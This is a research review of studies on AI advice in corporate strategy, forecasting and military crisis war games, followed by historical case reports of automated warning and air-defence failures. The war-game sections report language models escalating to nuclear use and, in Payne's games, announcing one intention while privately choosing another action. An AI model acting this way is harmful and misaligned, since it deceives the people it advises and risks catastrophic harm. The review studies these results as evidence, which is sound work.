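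### Plans written and judged by AI

Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making*, tested whether a language model could write a start-up's plan. They took five accepted and five rejected applications to a European accelerator, a programme that gives new companies money and mentoring. For each application, GPT-3.5, now long out of date, wrote the solution, market analysis and sales strategy from the entrepreneur's description of the problem. The researchers also used a language model to correct the entrepreneurs' spelling and grammar, so that tidier writing would not affect the ratings. Then 250 people with investment experience rated one version of each plan without knowing who had written it.

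The AI's plans scored 0.14 standard deviations higher than the entrepreneurs' plans. Evaluators recommended accepting the entrepreneurs' plans 57% of the time and the AI's about 5 percentage points more often. The AI's higher scores came from comparisons with applicants the accelerator had rejected, and its plans scored about the same as those of entrepreneurs it had accepted. The study used only ten problems, so the result may not generalise far. The entrepreneurs had also chosen the problem, and many strategy scholars consider that choice the hardest part of the job.

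The same paper tested AI as a judge of 138 plans from a start-up competition, each of which three to five investors had also scored. The AI's average scores had a correlation of 0.52 with the investors' average scores. The correlation between individual investors was only 0.25, but comparing the two figures favors the AI because averaging removes much of the noise in individual scores. Given that 0.25, the average scores of two separate panels of four investors should have a correlation of about 0.57, so the AI matched the investors roughly as well as a second panel would have.

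An executive who asks a chatbot once whether a plan is good gets a less dependable answer than one who combines many AI evaluations. In *Generative artificial intelligence and evaluating strategic decisions*, Doshi, Bell and colleagues (2025) used several language models, prompts and assigned roles to compare business models in two sets of 60, one generated by AI and one submitted to a competition. Individual evaluations were often inconsistent and biased, but rankings that combined many of them tended to resemble those of human experts.

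Agreement with experts is also a limited test, because the experts may be wrong. In *Can AI Do Strategy? A Dialogue and Debate* (Chatterji, Csaszar and colleagues, 2026), the strategy scholar Teppo Felin cites a finding by Gius that polarised opinions among judges are the best predictor of a start-up's success. If that is right, an AI that reproduces the judges' average opinion omits the most useful information they provide, which is how much they disagree.

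### Forecasts with known outcomes

Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026), in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, compared how well AI and people predicted real fundraising results. They took 30 American technology projects that were raising money on Kickstarter, a site where the public funds new products. GPT-5 condensed each project's page to about 500 words, leaving out its name and the money raised so far. Nineteen language models predicted which project in each possible pair would raise more. A group of 346 managers made the same prediction for three pairs each, and three investors with MBA training ranked all 30 projects on camera without any technology. The models and the people all finished in autumn 2025, while the fundraising was still open.

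| Forecaster | Pairs in the right order | Money raised by its top five picks, as a share of the best possible |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (best AI) | 79% | Over 83% |
| Best of the three investors | 67% | 50% |
| Managers' combined ranking | 56% | 85% |
| Chance | 50% | 19% |

The gap between the best AI and the best investor fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.063), partly because there were only 30 projects. Choosing the best of 19 models after seeing the results also exaggerates how well a company could expect its chosen model to do. On a second set of 26 projects, the models' ranking had a correlation of only 0.54 with their ranking on the first. But the GPT-5 models and Gemini 2.5 Pro did well on both sets, so a company would probably have got a good forecaster, if not the best one.

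Combining the best AI's ranking with the best investor's lowered its correlation with the real ranking from 0.74 to 0.67. If the two made independent errors, the investor would have been right in only about 35% of their disagreements, and in fewer if they tended to make the same mistakes. But the investors never saw the AI's forecasts, so the tournament can't show how they would have used an override. By design, everyone also read the same summaries, so the investors had no private information to draw on.

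The managers ranked pairs of projects little better than chance, but their top five projects raised far more than the best investor's top five. Their mistakes were mostly about mediocre projects, where mistakes matter little. They would have been better advisers for a fund that depends on a few big winners, though counting correct answers would not have shown this.

In *AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024), 991 people could consult an AI before forecasting. Some had one of two GPT-4 assistants, and the others had an older, weaker model that offered no forecasts. The GPT-4 assistants improved accuracy by about a quarter, even though the researchers had instructed one of them to be overconfident and neglect base rates. With one unusual question excluded, the good assistant improved accuracy by about 40% and the bad one by just under 30%. People evidently got something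 from the bad assistant besides its numbers, perhaps relevant facts or a reason to think again.

In *Research: Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions* (Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders, 2025), more than 300 managers and executives forecast the share price of the chipmaker Nvidia a month ahead, then revised their forecasts after a discussion with either ChatGPT or their peers. Those who used ChatGPT became more optimistic and more confident, and their revised forecasts were less accurate than those of the executives who had talked to peers. All the forecasts concerned one company, and the more optimistic ones would have been more accurate if Nvidia's shares had risen sharply.

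Simulations avoid the wait for outcomes. Allen and McDonald (2026), in *How Well Can AI Do Strategy?*, tested 34 language models on a business-school exercise in which a battery company must balance current profits against investment in a new technology. According to Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, the models outperformed human players. heise online's *AI as boss* reports that in another business game, GPT-4o beat the best students and managers on almost every measure but coped badly with market shocks. Neither game tested letting a person step in, which a company would most want during a shock.

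### When people choose which advice to follow

*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) reports the experiment with the most at stake for its participants. It randomly assigned 640 small-business owners in Kenya to receive either a standard business guide or a GPT-4-based AI mentor on WhatsApp. Owners with the AI mentor described their problems to it, received suggestions and decided what to do. The study measured success by revenue and profit.

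The published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports no detectable average effect. Owners whose businesses had been doing badly did nearly 10% worse because of the AI, while those who had been doing well may have gained over 15%. The two groups asked similar questions and got similar advice, but acted on different parts of it. Weaker owners tended to follow generic suggestions to cut prices and advertise more, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*. Stronger owners picked ideas that suited their situation, as when a car-wash owner began selling cold drinks to waiting customers.

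An early draft instead attributed the split to the weaker owners asking about harder problems, so the split is better established than its cause. If the published explanation is right, the value of the AI's list depended on the owner's private information. Averaging the two groups would have hidden a harm to the people such services are usually meant to help.

Kanis, Mann and Stumpf-Wollersheim had people evaluate strategic options under time pressure. With AI, participants considered more factors, but they felt more overloaded and had less sense of ownership of the result, and their foresight did not improve, according to the Academy of Management.

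### Changing how the work is divided

In *Beyond Black Boxes*, Camuffo and colleagues (2026) asked 976 managers to plan a profitable start-up that would halve restaurants' food waste within five years. Each manager wrote a first plan alone and was then assigned to revise it without help, with ordinary GPT-4o, or with a system that ran on the same model but directed each request to a specialised assistant. One assistant helped to build a causal theory of why the business would succeed, and another explained and coached.

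Two experts rated the plans from 1 to 5 without knowing which group had written them. Plans revised with ordinary GPT-4o scored about a quarter of a point higher than plans managers revised alone, while the structured system made no difference on average. But managers who used the structured system raised their own estimates of success by 3.3 percentage points more than managers who worked alone. Experienced managers wrote better plans with it and did not become overconfident, whereas highly educated managers became more confident without writing better plans. Splitting the sample this way can produce patterns by chance, so these subgroup results need to be replicated. Camuffo and colleagues also deliberately used an easy task and a simplified version of their system.

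*My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with a large European savings bank in which customers received investment advice either from an AI alone or from a banker who had seen the AI's advice and could change it. The bankers' overrides did not make the advice worse. Customers were more likely to follow advice that a banker had approved, particularly on riskier investments, and they earned more as a result.

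The bankers helped mainly by making good advice more persuasive. Customers did not seem to think the banker had improved the advice, but they found it more appealing with a person involved. This benefit is unrelated to catching errors, and a banker's involvement would presumably make bad advice more persuasive too.

| Study | Who supplied the information | Who recommended | Who decided | Measure of success | What the design varied |
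|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keding and Meissner | Researchers | Adviser labelled as AI or not | Executive | None | The label |
| Csaszar and colleagues, written plans | Entrepreneur | AI or entrepreneur | Nobody | Investors' ratings | Who wrote most of the plan |
| Doshi and colleagues | Authors of the business models | AI and experts, separately | Nobody | Agreement with experts | Models, roles and prompts |
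| Csaszar and colleagues, Kickstarter | AI summaries | AI and people, separately | Nobody | Money raised | Who forecast |
| Schoenegger and colleagues | Forecaster and AI | AI | Forecaster | Accuracy | Quality of the AI |
| Parra-Moyano and colleagues | Researchers | ChatGPT or peers | Executive | Accuracy | Source of advice |
| Otis and colleagues | Owner | AI or printed guide | Owner | Revenue and profit | Presence of AI |
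| Camuffo and colleagues | Researchers | No one, chatbot or structured system | Manager | Experts' ratings | How AI took part |
| Yang and colleagues | Bank | AI, with or without a banker | Customer | Customers' returns | Whether a banker had the final say on the advice |

None of these experiments randomised the advice that a real board received before a real decision. The closest evidence on a typical board decision concerns acquisitions. *Can AI Do Strategy?*, the introduction to a 2026 special issue of *Strategy Science*, describes work by Kumar and colleagues in which machine learning predicted the stock market's reaction to acquisitions better than human decision-makers did. That reaction is only investors' first guess at whether an acquisition will pay off, and a board may know things about the other company that investors don't.

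### Whether an AI could be the strategist

In *AI as Strategist*, Gans (2025) examines what would happen if an AI set a company's strategy. He uses Van den Steen's definition of strategy as "the smallest set of choices to optimally guide other choices". In his model, a company makes several linked decisions. Each earns money if it suits the market, and each pair earns more if the two fit together, as a luxury brand fits small-batch production. Managers can disagree about the right choice even after seeing the same evidence. The strategist investigates and announces some decisions, and managers adapt their own if they find the announcement credible.

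A strategist can therefore add value without having better judgment than anyone else. Suppose two managers are each right about the market 60% of the time, each right choice earns 1, and two choices that fit together earn an extra 3. If the managers choose separately and their choices never fit, they earn 1.2 on average. If an AI that is right only 40% of the time announces one of the choices, and the other manager gives up his own preference to fit it, they earn 3.4 on average.

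In this example, the simple override condition leaves out a cost of overriding the strategy. A manager who goes back to his own preference gains 0.6 on average but loses the 3 that came from fitting together. Objections are worth much more before the strategy is announced than after, so an organisation that wants people to challenge an AI's strategy should have them do it while the strategy is still a draft.

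Gans assumes that AI is strongest where data are plentiful, and that managers find it most credible there. AI then needs the least formal authority where it is strongest, because managers follow it anyway. Authority to impose decisions would make the most difference where data are scarce and managers doubt the AI, but the AI's judgment is also weakest there, which is a good reason to withhold that authority. Gans calls the paper a thought experiment, and algorithm aversion makes the assumption about credibility doubtful.

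Felin argues in the debate that AI cannot do strategy at all. In his view, a strategist needs a causal theory, meaning a reasoned belief about why something nobody has tried would create value. Data can't supply such a theory because they describe what has already happened, mostly to other companies. He imagines a language model trained on everything scientists had written by 1633, when Galileo was defending the idea that the Earth moves round the Sun. The model would have repeated the orthodox view that Galileo was wrong.

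Felin also cites a study by Bonelli of venture capitalists. Those who used machine learning and similar tools got better at predicting outcomes that followed historical patterns, but backed fewer of the unusual companies that became rare, enormous successes. Bonelli compared users with non-users, who may have differed in other ways. Still, these were real investments, and the tools narrowed what investors chose even though people made the final decisions.

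Csaszar replies that people, too, learn only from the past, and that AI can search far more combinations of ideas and have several agents criticise them. AI systems have also made original discoveries in science, which is hard to reconcile with Felin's claim that they can only recombine old patterns. But scientists can usually test a discovery. Felin's objection is stronger as a point about evidence, because past cases are little help in predicting whether a truly new strategy will work, whoever thought of it. The Kickstarter result doesn't answer this objection, as Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde accept, because those projects came with standardised descriptions and quick results.

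Csaszar thinks AI can do strategy if researchers find ways to score strategic decisions, so that AI can learn from the scores. Until then, he would keep human oversight where stakes are high and feedback is weak. The introduction to the special issue predicts that companies will delegate decisions to AI when feedback is frequent, losses are limited or reversible, the objective is clear and someone is accountable. Adjusting prices can meet all four conditions, but closing a strait meets only the accountability condition, and only if a minister accepts responsibility for a recommendation she may not fully understand.

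AI may still be useful in such a crisis. In the study by Sen and colleagues described in the introduction, people and eight language models matched business problems to earlier cases. People overlooked many valid analogies but rarely used a false one, while the models found nearly all the valid ones along with many that didn't fit. A government could have an AI list past crises and have officials strike out the misleading comparisons. Before relying on this, it should test whether officials can still recognise a false analogy when an AI has argued for it well.

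## Experiments and war games on military and foreign-policy decisions

Recognising an AI's mistake matters most in a military crisis, where researchers can't run experiments. Instead, they have asked people to identify aircraft using AI advice, given the same fictional crises to experts and language models, and compared battle plans written by officers with those written by software.

### Friend or enemy

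In the largest of these experiments, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023; journal version 2024), Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, whether aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. Participants first practised on five aircraft and learned whether they were right. They then judged ten more, with parts of the aircraft hidden and seven or ten seconds for each. After most answers, they received advice and could change their minds.

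Horowitz and Kahn told participants that the advice came from either a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and that this adviser had either "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still going through it. They made the advice right or wrong at random. People changed their answers most often when the advice came from a well-tested human, but if the adviser was still in testing, they did so more often for an AI than for a human.

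Reliance on the AI first rose and then fell as people's experience of AI increased. The table gives the estimated chance that someone changed their answer after AI advice.

| Measure of AI background | Lowest score | Peak | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity (hearing or reading about AI) | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge (two quiz questions) | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience (programming, using AI applications) | 20% | 25% | 18% |
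| All three combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

Horowitz and Kahn conclude that people who know nothing about AI tend to avoid it, people who know a little trust it too much, and people who know a lot use it more appropriately. But participants who changed their answers didn't necessarily trust the advice too much. The average participant identified only 2.65 of the five practice aircraft correctly, barely better than chance. Someone who is guessing has good reason to follow a well-tested adviser, and participants couldn't know that the advice was right only half the time.

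The results of participants' switches are better evidence that experience helped. Among participants who had done badly in practice, the share of switches that corrected a mistake rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as AI background increased. Few people were at the top of the scale, though, since only 25 participants answered both quiz questions correctly.

Wrong AI advice misled future army officers less often than it misled civilians. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. On the easier aircraft, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the civilians. About half the advice was wrong, so wrong advice misled cadets about 8% of the time and civilians about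 18%.

Military training may explain the difference, but the cadets were also better at the task. They identified 77% of practice aircraft correctly, compared with 52% for the civilians. The difference between the groups remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for these practice scores. The cadets also answered in 2025, when AI was more familiar than it was when the civilians answered in 2022.

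Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice equally often, in about 45% of trials, and treat this as algorithm aversion. That figure is probably misleading, because the analysis seems to include trials in which the advice agreed with the cadet's first answer and there was nothing to change. The cadets judged five easier aircraft each, and about four in nine came with AI advice, which makes roughly 524 trials. The analysis covers 516, or nearly all of them. In many of the trials counted as rejections, the cadet may already have been right.

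The experiment also couldn't measure what cadets do when a system fails to flag a threat, because they always had an aircraft to classify.

### Experts and language models in the same crisis

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared 214 national-security experts, in 48 teams, with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, language models that are now out of date. In the scenario, many small Chinese militia vessels confront an American aircraft-carrier group near the Taiwan Strait. Each team advises the US president on when to open fire and how to use a new AI-enabled weapon. The weapon then misfires and causes casualties on the Chinese vessels, and the team recommends what to do next. The experts and the models played separately, with one model simulating a whole team.

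The game offered 21 actions. For 16 of them, the rate at which GPT-3.5 chose the action did not differ significantly from the experts' rate. The same was true of 10 actions for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. These counts may overstate the agreement, since 48 teams are too few to reveal moderate differences.

In the first round, all three models were more likely than the experts to recommend holding fire unless fired upon. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to recommend letting the AI weapon handle targeting. In the second round, all three were more likely than the experts to recommend a surge in arms production. GPT-3.5 was also more likely to recommend calling up reserves, GPT-4 to recommend gathering intelligence at home, and GPT-4o to recommend using special forces.

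The president had three priorities, in this order: protecting American lives, limiting damage to the ships and avoiding escalation. When Lamparth and colleagues added these to the briefing, GPT-3.5 became more likely to recommend firing on the Chinese vessels, even though one of the priorities was to avoid escalation. The other two models did not, although they chose some of the hold-fire options less often.

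The models also gave more aggressive advice when asked to simulate the team's discussion first than when asked directly for a decision. Simulating the discussion brought GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 closer to the experts' level of aggressiveness. Whether a model appears more aggressive than people therefore depends partly on the prompt.

The simulated advisers rarely disagreed, even when told to debate, so an official who asked one of these models for the views of six advisers would mostly have got the same view from each. Describing all of them as "strict pacifists" or "aggressive sociopaths" made no significant difference to their choices.

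*Artificial Instinct* (National Security Institute, 2024) reports a different result from a smaller game, a Taiwan Strait crisis played in December 2023. The human team was proactive and at times aggressive, while the AI's recommendations were more reactive and defensive. One game is little evidence, but together the two studies give reason to doubt that AI advice is generally more aggressive than human advice.

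### Games played only by models

Other researchers have removed people from the game. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), the best-known early example, had language models run eight imaginary countries. According to Discover Magazine's *AI Wargames More Likely to End in Nuclear Attack*, the same model played every country in a game and could choose anything from messaging an ally to launching a nuclear attack. All five models tested escalated to some extent, even from a neutral start. The models were from the GPT-4 and Claude 2 generation, so the results are now mainly of historical interest.

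Newer models have escalated too, at least under some conditions. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games. In each turn, a model went through these steps:

1. It assessed the situation, its opponent and its own judgment.
2. It predicted the opponent's next move.
3. It announced an intention and privately chose an action, which could be different.

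Both sides chose simultaneously from 30 options, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. To represent accidents, the simulation occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one and showed the change only to the side that had made the move.

At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95% of games. King's College London's *Artificial Intelligence Under Nuclear Pressure* describes these as threats, but Payne counts them as use. The table shows how often each model reached each of three levels of escalation, including by accident.

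| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic nuclear strike or went further | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% of games | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice, both times because an accident escalated a choice that was already extreme. Gemini deliberately chose all-out war once. No model chose any of the eight options that involved giving something up, even when it was losing.

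In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons 17% of the time and never won. In games with a deadline, it used them every time and won 75%. The deadline games also had different scenarios, some about a regime's survival, so time pressure may not be the only cause. But if deadlines affect advice in the same way, a system told that an officer has ten minutes to decide could recommend harsher action than it would on the same evidence with no time limit.

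A model's objective may matter even more. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) simulated a border crisis between two nuclear powers run by AI. When the players set their own aims, they avoided war, even when one side had extra nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson explicitly told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, the game ended in nuclear use.

Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie had suggested that models escalate because they learn from texts full of threats and deterrence theory. League and Dawson propose that the game's objectives cause the escalation instead, but accept that a few runs of each version can't settle the question. League and Dawson's players also wrote their own moves, whereas Payne's chose from a list, which could have caused the difference.

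All of these models were acting as leaders. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing advice by asking eight models to recommend an action in 151 written scenarios. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons between 8% and 23% of the time. Almost all of these recommendations were for threats, and no model recommended nuclear use in more than 1.9% of its answers. This is far below the rates in Payne's games. The comparison is loose, though, because each model gave a single recommendation per scenario, so an opponent could not respond and the crisis could not build.

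The models' advice was also inconsistent. Jensen and colleagues asked each question five times with the options in random order, and a model gave the same answer all five times for only 43% of the escalation prompts. A minister who asks once therefore can't tell whether the answer is the model's usual one. Seven of the eight models recommended nuclear options most often when advising North Korea.

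Games and tests like these show what an AI might advise, but they provide no evidence about how leaders would treat the advice, because no leader receives it. If a model recommends a nuclear threat in a fifth of crises, the effect on policy could range from none, if officials always refuse, to a serious danger, if tired officials agree.

### Battle plans from people and machines

In 2025 the US Air Force ran three experiments in Las Vegas, called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), to test AI with the people who might use it. Participants had to produce courses of action, which are plans for matching aircraft and other forces to a military problem.

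The machines were much faster than people. In the second experiment, they made recommendations in under ten seconds and produced 30 times as many options as teams without them, according to Shephard Media's *US Air Force DASH 2 experiment compares AI and human judgement*. Air University's *Air Force Experiments With AI Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* reports that two companies' systems each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, with accuracy similar to people's. In one case, 70% of the recommendations were valid, and a single change to the algorithm would have raised this above 90%.

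The third experiment involved more complex plans. The U.S. Air Force's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that AI systems produced them in under a minute and that 97% of the best system's plans were viable and tactically valid. People took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans met that standard.

These percentages depend on who judged the plans and whether the judges knew which ones came from a machine. The Air Force ran the second experiment with its own research laboratory, and the results come from its own announcements. Comparing the best machine with people in general also makes the machines look better. The tests also produced hallucinations, which are false statements that an AI presents as fact, as the title of The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* indicates.

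ExecutiveGov reports that operators in the third experiment kept the authority to decide and became more confident in the tools over its course. That confidence is useful only if they could still tell bad plans from good ones.

There could be too many plans to check properly. Six thousand solutions to 20 problems is 300 per problem, and if 70% are valid, 90 of the 300 are not. An officer who spent ten seconds on each plan would need 50 minutes to check all 300, much longer than the 19 minutes people took to write a plan by hand in the third experiment.

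Offering an officer several plans could make overrides less risky. Suppose she receives one plan from a system whose plans are valid 97% of the time. If she rejects it and writes her own, which has a 48% chance of being valid, her overrides help only if she is at least 35 times as likely to reject an invalid plan as a valid one. If she instead picks another of the system's plans, and its errors are independent, she only needs to be more likely to reject an invalid plan than a valid one. This advantage disappears if all the plans rest on the same mistake, such as a wrong position for the enemy.

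### Few games vary the division of work

Very few war games randomly assign people to different divisions of work between humans and AI, such as an AI that only warns or one that also recommends a response, though some vary something similar.

In Lamparth and colleagues' game, the experts chose whether to forbid the AI weapon, allow it only to help with targeting, or let it operate automatically. The researchers randomly varied how accurate teams were told the weapon was and how well trained its crew was. Neither had a detectable effect on what the experts recommended. With about 12 teams for each combination, a modest effect could have gone undetected, but one might have expected accuracy to have a large effect, since it is an obvious reason to delegate more.

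CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes randomised crisis games from early 2023 whose players had at least ten years' experience in national security. The games varied how much players knew about a rival's use of AI, rather than how the players used AI themselves. The National Security Institute's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) reports an Arctic crisis game with NATO defence attachés in which the AI played the opponent rather than an adviser.

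There is a little evidence about decision times. Horowitz and Kahn's participants changed their answers more often in the harder rounds, which combined shorter time limits with better-hidden aircraft. Those rounds always came last, so tiredness or practice may also have contributed. The participants had only three fewer seconds to identify an aircraft, which is very different from having three fewer hours to decide on a blockade.

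Cost is one reason such games are rare. *The Prompt War* (2025), a study of how AI decides on military interventions, argues that researchers can't run games combining people and machines often enough to isolate what drives the decisions. Suppose 30% of teams would act on a false warning if the AI recommended a response, and 10% would if it only flagged the warning. To detect that difference reliably, researchers would need about 62 teams for each design. If the teams were the same size as those in Lamparth and colleagues' study, the two designs together would require roughly 550 experts, more than twice as many as that study recruited.

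Using models as the players would be cheaper, but it would assume how people decide, which is what the games are meant to test. *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming* (Cohen, 2026) argues that even a model that could mirror human decisions would not capture how strange people are. An AI can more safely play the opponent, as in the Arctic game, because researchers can then observe how real officials respond.

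### Players who risk nothing

A player who starts a war in a game faces no consequences, so they might behave differently in a real crisis, though it is hard to know whether they would rely on an AI more or less. Without real danger, players may not bother to check an AI's advice, but they may also overrule it more freely because nobody will blame them if they are wrong. The behaviour of bail judges before elections suggests that a game without blame could underestimate how readily officials accept cautious advice.

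Games have other weaknesses as experiments. League and Dawson note that games push players to act, whereas real governments often wait. Players' backgrounds and moods also affect the results. Most of the supposedly scientific games that League and Dawson reviewed had too few runs or lacked proper comparison groups.

The main defence of experiments and war games is that nobody can randomise real crises. No two states have fought a nuclear war, and a single real decision can't show how others would have decided. The Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged a missile warning to be false in 1983, but his case can't show what other officers would have done with the same screen. An article in War on the Rocks describes games as arguably more realistic than surveys because players' decisions have consequences within the game.

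Researchers need war games, but that need is not a reason to believe the results. The rates at which players escalate or accept advice are poor forecasts of what governments will do. Differences between two system designs tested in the same game are more credible, because the players risk nothing with either. If teams act on a false warning more often when the AI recommends a response than when it only issues an alert, low stakes alone can't explain the difference.

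Experiments and war games could still exaggerate or understate the gap between the two designs. In a real crisis, frightened officials might check every recommendation so carefully that both designs produce the same decisions, or they might be so overwhelmed that the gap grows. Researchers could test this in part by making some teams defend their decisions to senior officers afterwards. If the gap stayed about the same for those teams, researchers would have more reason to expect it in a real crisis.

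## Case reports from warning, air-defence and air-traffic systems, 1979–2003

In six incidents between 1979 and 2003, unlike in war games, lives depended on whether people accepted or rejected an automated system's output. The systems were much simpler than modern AI but divided the work similarly, with machines monitoring and classifying and people able to overrule them. Investigators later reconstructed most of the incidents in detail, sometimes second by second.

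### False missile warnings in 1979 and 1980

American satellites detected the heat of rocket motors, and ground radars tracked missiles in flight. Senators Hart and Goldwater investigated this system after it raised false alarms. In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), they explain that computers at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command, analysed the data and sent the results to three other command posts, including one in the Pentagon and one belonging to the Strategic Air Command, which controlled the nuclear bombers. The satellites and one type of radar also sent data directly to every post, so duty officers could compare it with NORAD's analysis. They had to be quick, because a Soviet land-based missile would arrive in about 30 minutes and one from a submarine could arrive sooner.

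On 9 November 1979, NORAD's computers showed a mass Soviet attack. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO, attributes this to test data that had entered the live system by mistake. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), ten fighters took off, as did the president's emergency command aircraft, without the president. Bomber crews boarded their planes. After about six minutes, satellite data had failed to confirm the attack, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* (2015).

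Officers had little reason to doubt the display, because the test data simulated an attack and produced a recognisable pattern, as PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* notes. The satellites and radars exposed the error because the test data hadn't passed through them.

On 3 June 1980, the Strategic Air Command's screens showed two submarine-launched missiles, then more missiles 18 seconds later. Its duty controller ordered bomber crews to start their engines. Hart and Goldwater report that all the command posts rejected the warning within minutes because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no logical pattern, and different posts were seeing different attacks. A faulty chip in NORAD's communications equipment had been replacing zeros with twos in the messages that NORAD constantly sent to test its lines. NORAD's staff couldn't see the messages they were transmitting.

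Rejecting the warning didn't immediately stop the response. The Pentagon's duty officer called a conference of senior commanders, partly to make sure everyone knew there was no attack. But calling the conference also triggered precautions, and an airborne command post in the Pacific took off after NORAD's commander confirmed there was no threat. Three days later, NORAD reproduced the fault while looking for its cause, and bomber crews started their engines again.

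Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had not come close to nuclear war. In 1985, GAO testified that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Both could be right, since moving bombers is many steps short of launching an attack. The political scientist Scott Sagan, cited by the National Security Archive, argues that the same errors might have been more dangerous during a political crisis or a Soviet missile test. The military's remedies included a separate test site and a display of NORAD's outgoing messages. The military also instructed the bomber command to compare NORAD's warnings with the direct sensor data, under most conditions, before alerting its crews.

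### Stanislav Petrov in 1983

In September 1983, Stanislav Petrov was on duty at the command centre for the Soviet Union's early-warning satellites when its computer reported a handful of American missile launches. His job was to assess warnings and report them to his superiors. He did not control any missiles, and he couldn't withhold the alarm because the computer sent it up the chain of command automatically.

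Petrov told his superiors that the alarm was false. His training had led him to expect an attack with hundreds of missiles, and no radar had confirmed this one. He wasn't certain, and it took courage to contradict a system whose designers were proud that computers, not people, made the assessment.

The popular claim that Petrov prevented a nuclear war probably goes too far. At least three more levels of command, ending with the General Staff, would have assessed the warning. As far as is known, Soviet plans called for waiting until nuclear weapons had exploded on Soviet territory before retaliating. On a warning alone, the General Staff would at most have issued a preliminary command to ready its forces. Nobody knows what would have happened if Petrov had confirmed the alarm. The evidence is thinner than for the American warnings because much of it comes from his own recollections.

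### USS Vincennes in 1988

On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from an airport that military aircraft also used. Seven minutes later, the Vincennes fired two missiles at the airliner, killing about 290 people. Rear Admiral Fogarty's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) compared the crew's testimony with the ship's data tapes.

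The ship's Aegis combat system correctly tracked the airliner, which was climbing inside a commercial air corridor and transmitting the type of identification code that civilian aircraft use. But one operator reported a military code associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. He had left his identification equipment set to the area around the airport as the airliner flew away, so he probably picked up a military aircraft on the ground. The crew then labelled the airliner an F-14 on the ship's large screen, where the operator's mistake looked like information from the system.

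In the last half-minute or so before the captain decided to fire, another crew member reported that the aircraft was descending. The tapes show that it was above 11,000 feet and still climbing. The large screen didn't display altitude, but the captain's main adviser on air threats could have seen the true altitude at a glance on his own console. He passed on the report without checking, and testified that he had trusted people he knew to be reliable.

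The captain, Will Rogers, had known about the possible threat for about three minutes and 40 seconds, while also directing the gun battle. He had planned to fire at 20 miles but held back. When one officer suggested that the aircraft might be commercial, Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him. The regional commander gave his approval and told Rogers to warn the aircraft first, but he had no live data link and couldn't check the identification, so his approval added no new evidence.

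Fogarty thought that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the combat system's data. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, was less sure, arguing that an attacker could also have used a civilian code and flown in an air corridor, and that nothing on the sensors clearly ruled out an F-14. The captain of another ship, USS Sides, judged the aircraft harmless, partly because it would not pass close to his ship and was emitting no detectable radar signals. His judgment is a useful but imperfect comparison, because the aircraft was heading for the Vincennes and his ship wasn't in the gunfight.

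### Überlingen in 2002

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo plane were on crossing courses at 36,000 feet over southern Germany. Both carried TCAS, a system that coordinates two aircraft by instructing one to climb and the other to descend. TCAS instructed the Tupolev's crew to climb. At about the same time, according to SKYbrary, a Swiss air traffic controller told them to descend.

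*Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from Germany's accident investigation bureau, the BFU, includes the cockpit conversation. One of the Tupolev's crew said of TCAS, "It says 'climb'", and another said of the controller, "He is guiding us down". The Tupolev descended, and so did the Boeing, whose own TCAS had commanded a descent. Eight seconds before the collision, the Tupolev's TCAS issued a command to climb faster. All 71 people on the two aircraft died.

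The night was clear and the pilots could also see each other's aircraft, according to RVS's *Tu154M and B757, midair collision, near Überlingen, Lake Constance, Germany, July 2002*. But they had less than a minute, and another aircraft's height is hard to judge from its lights in the dark.

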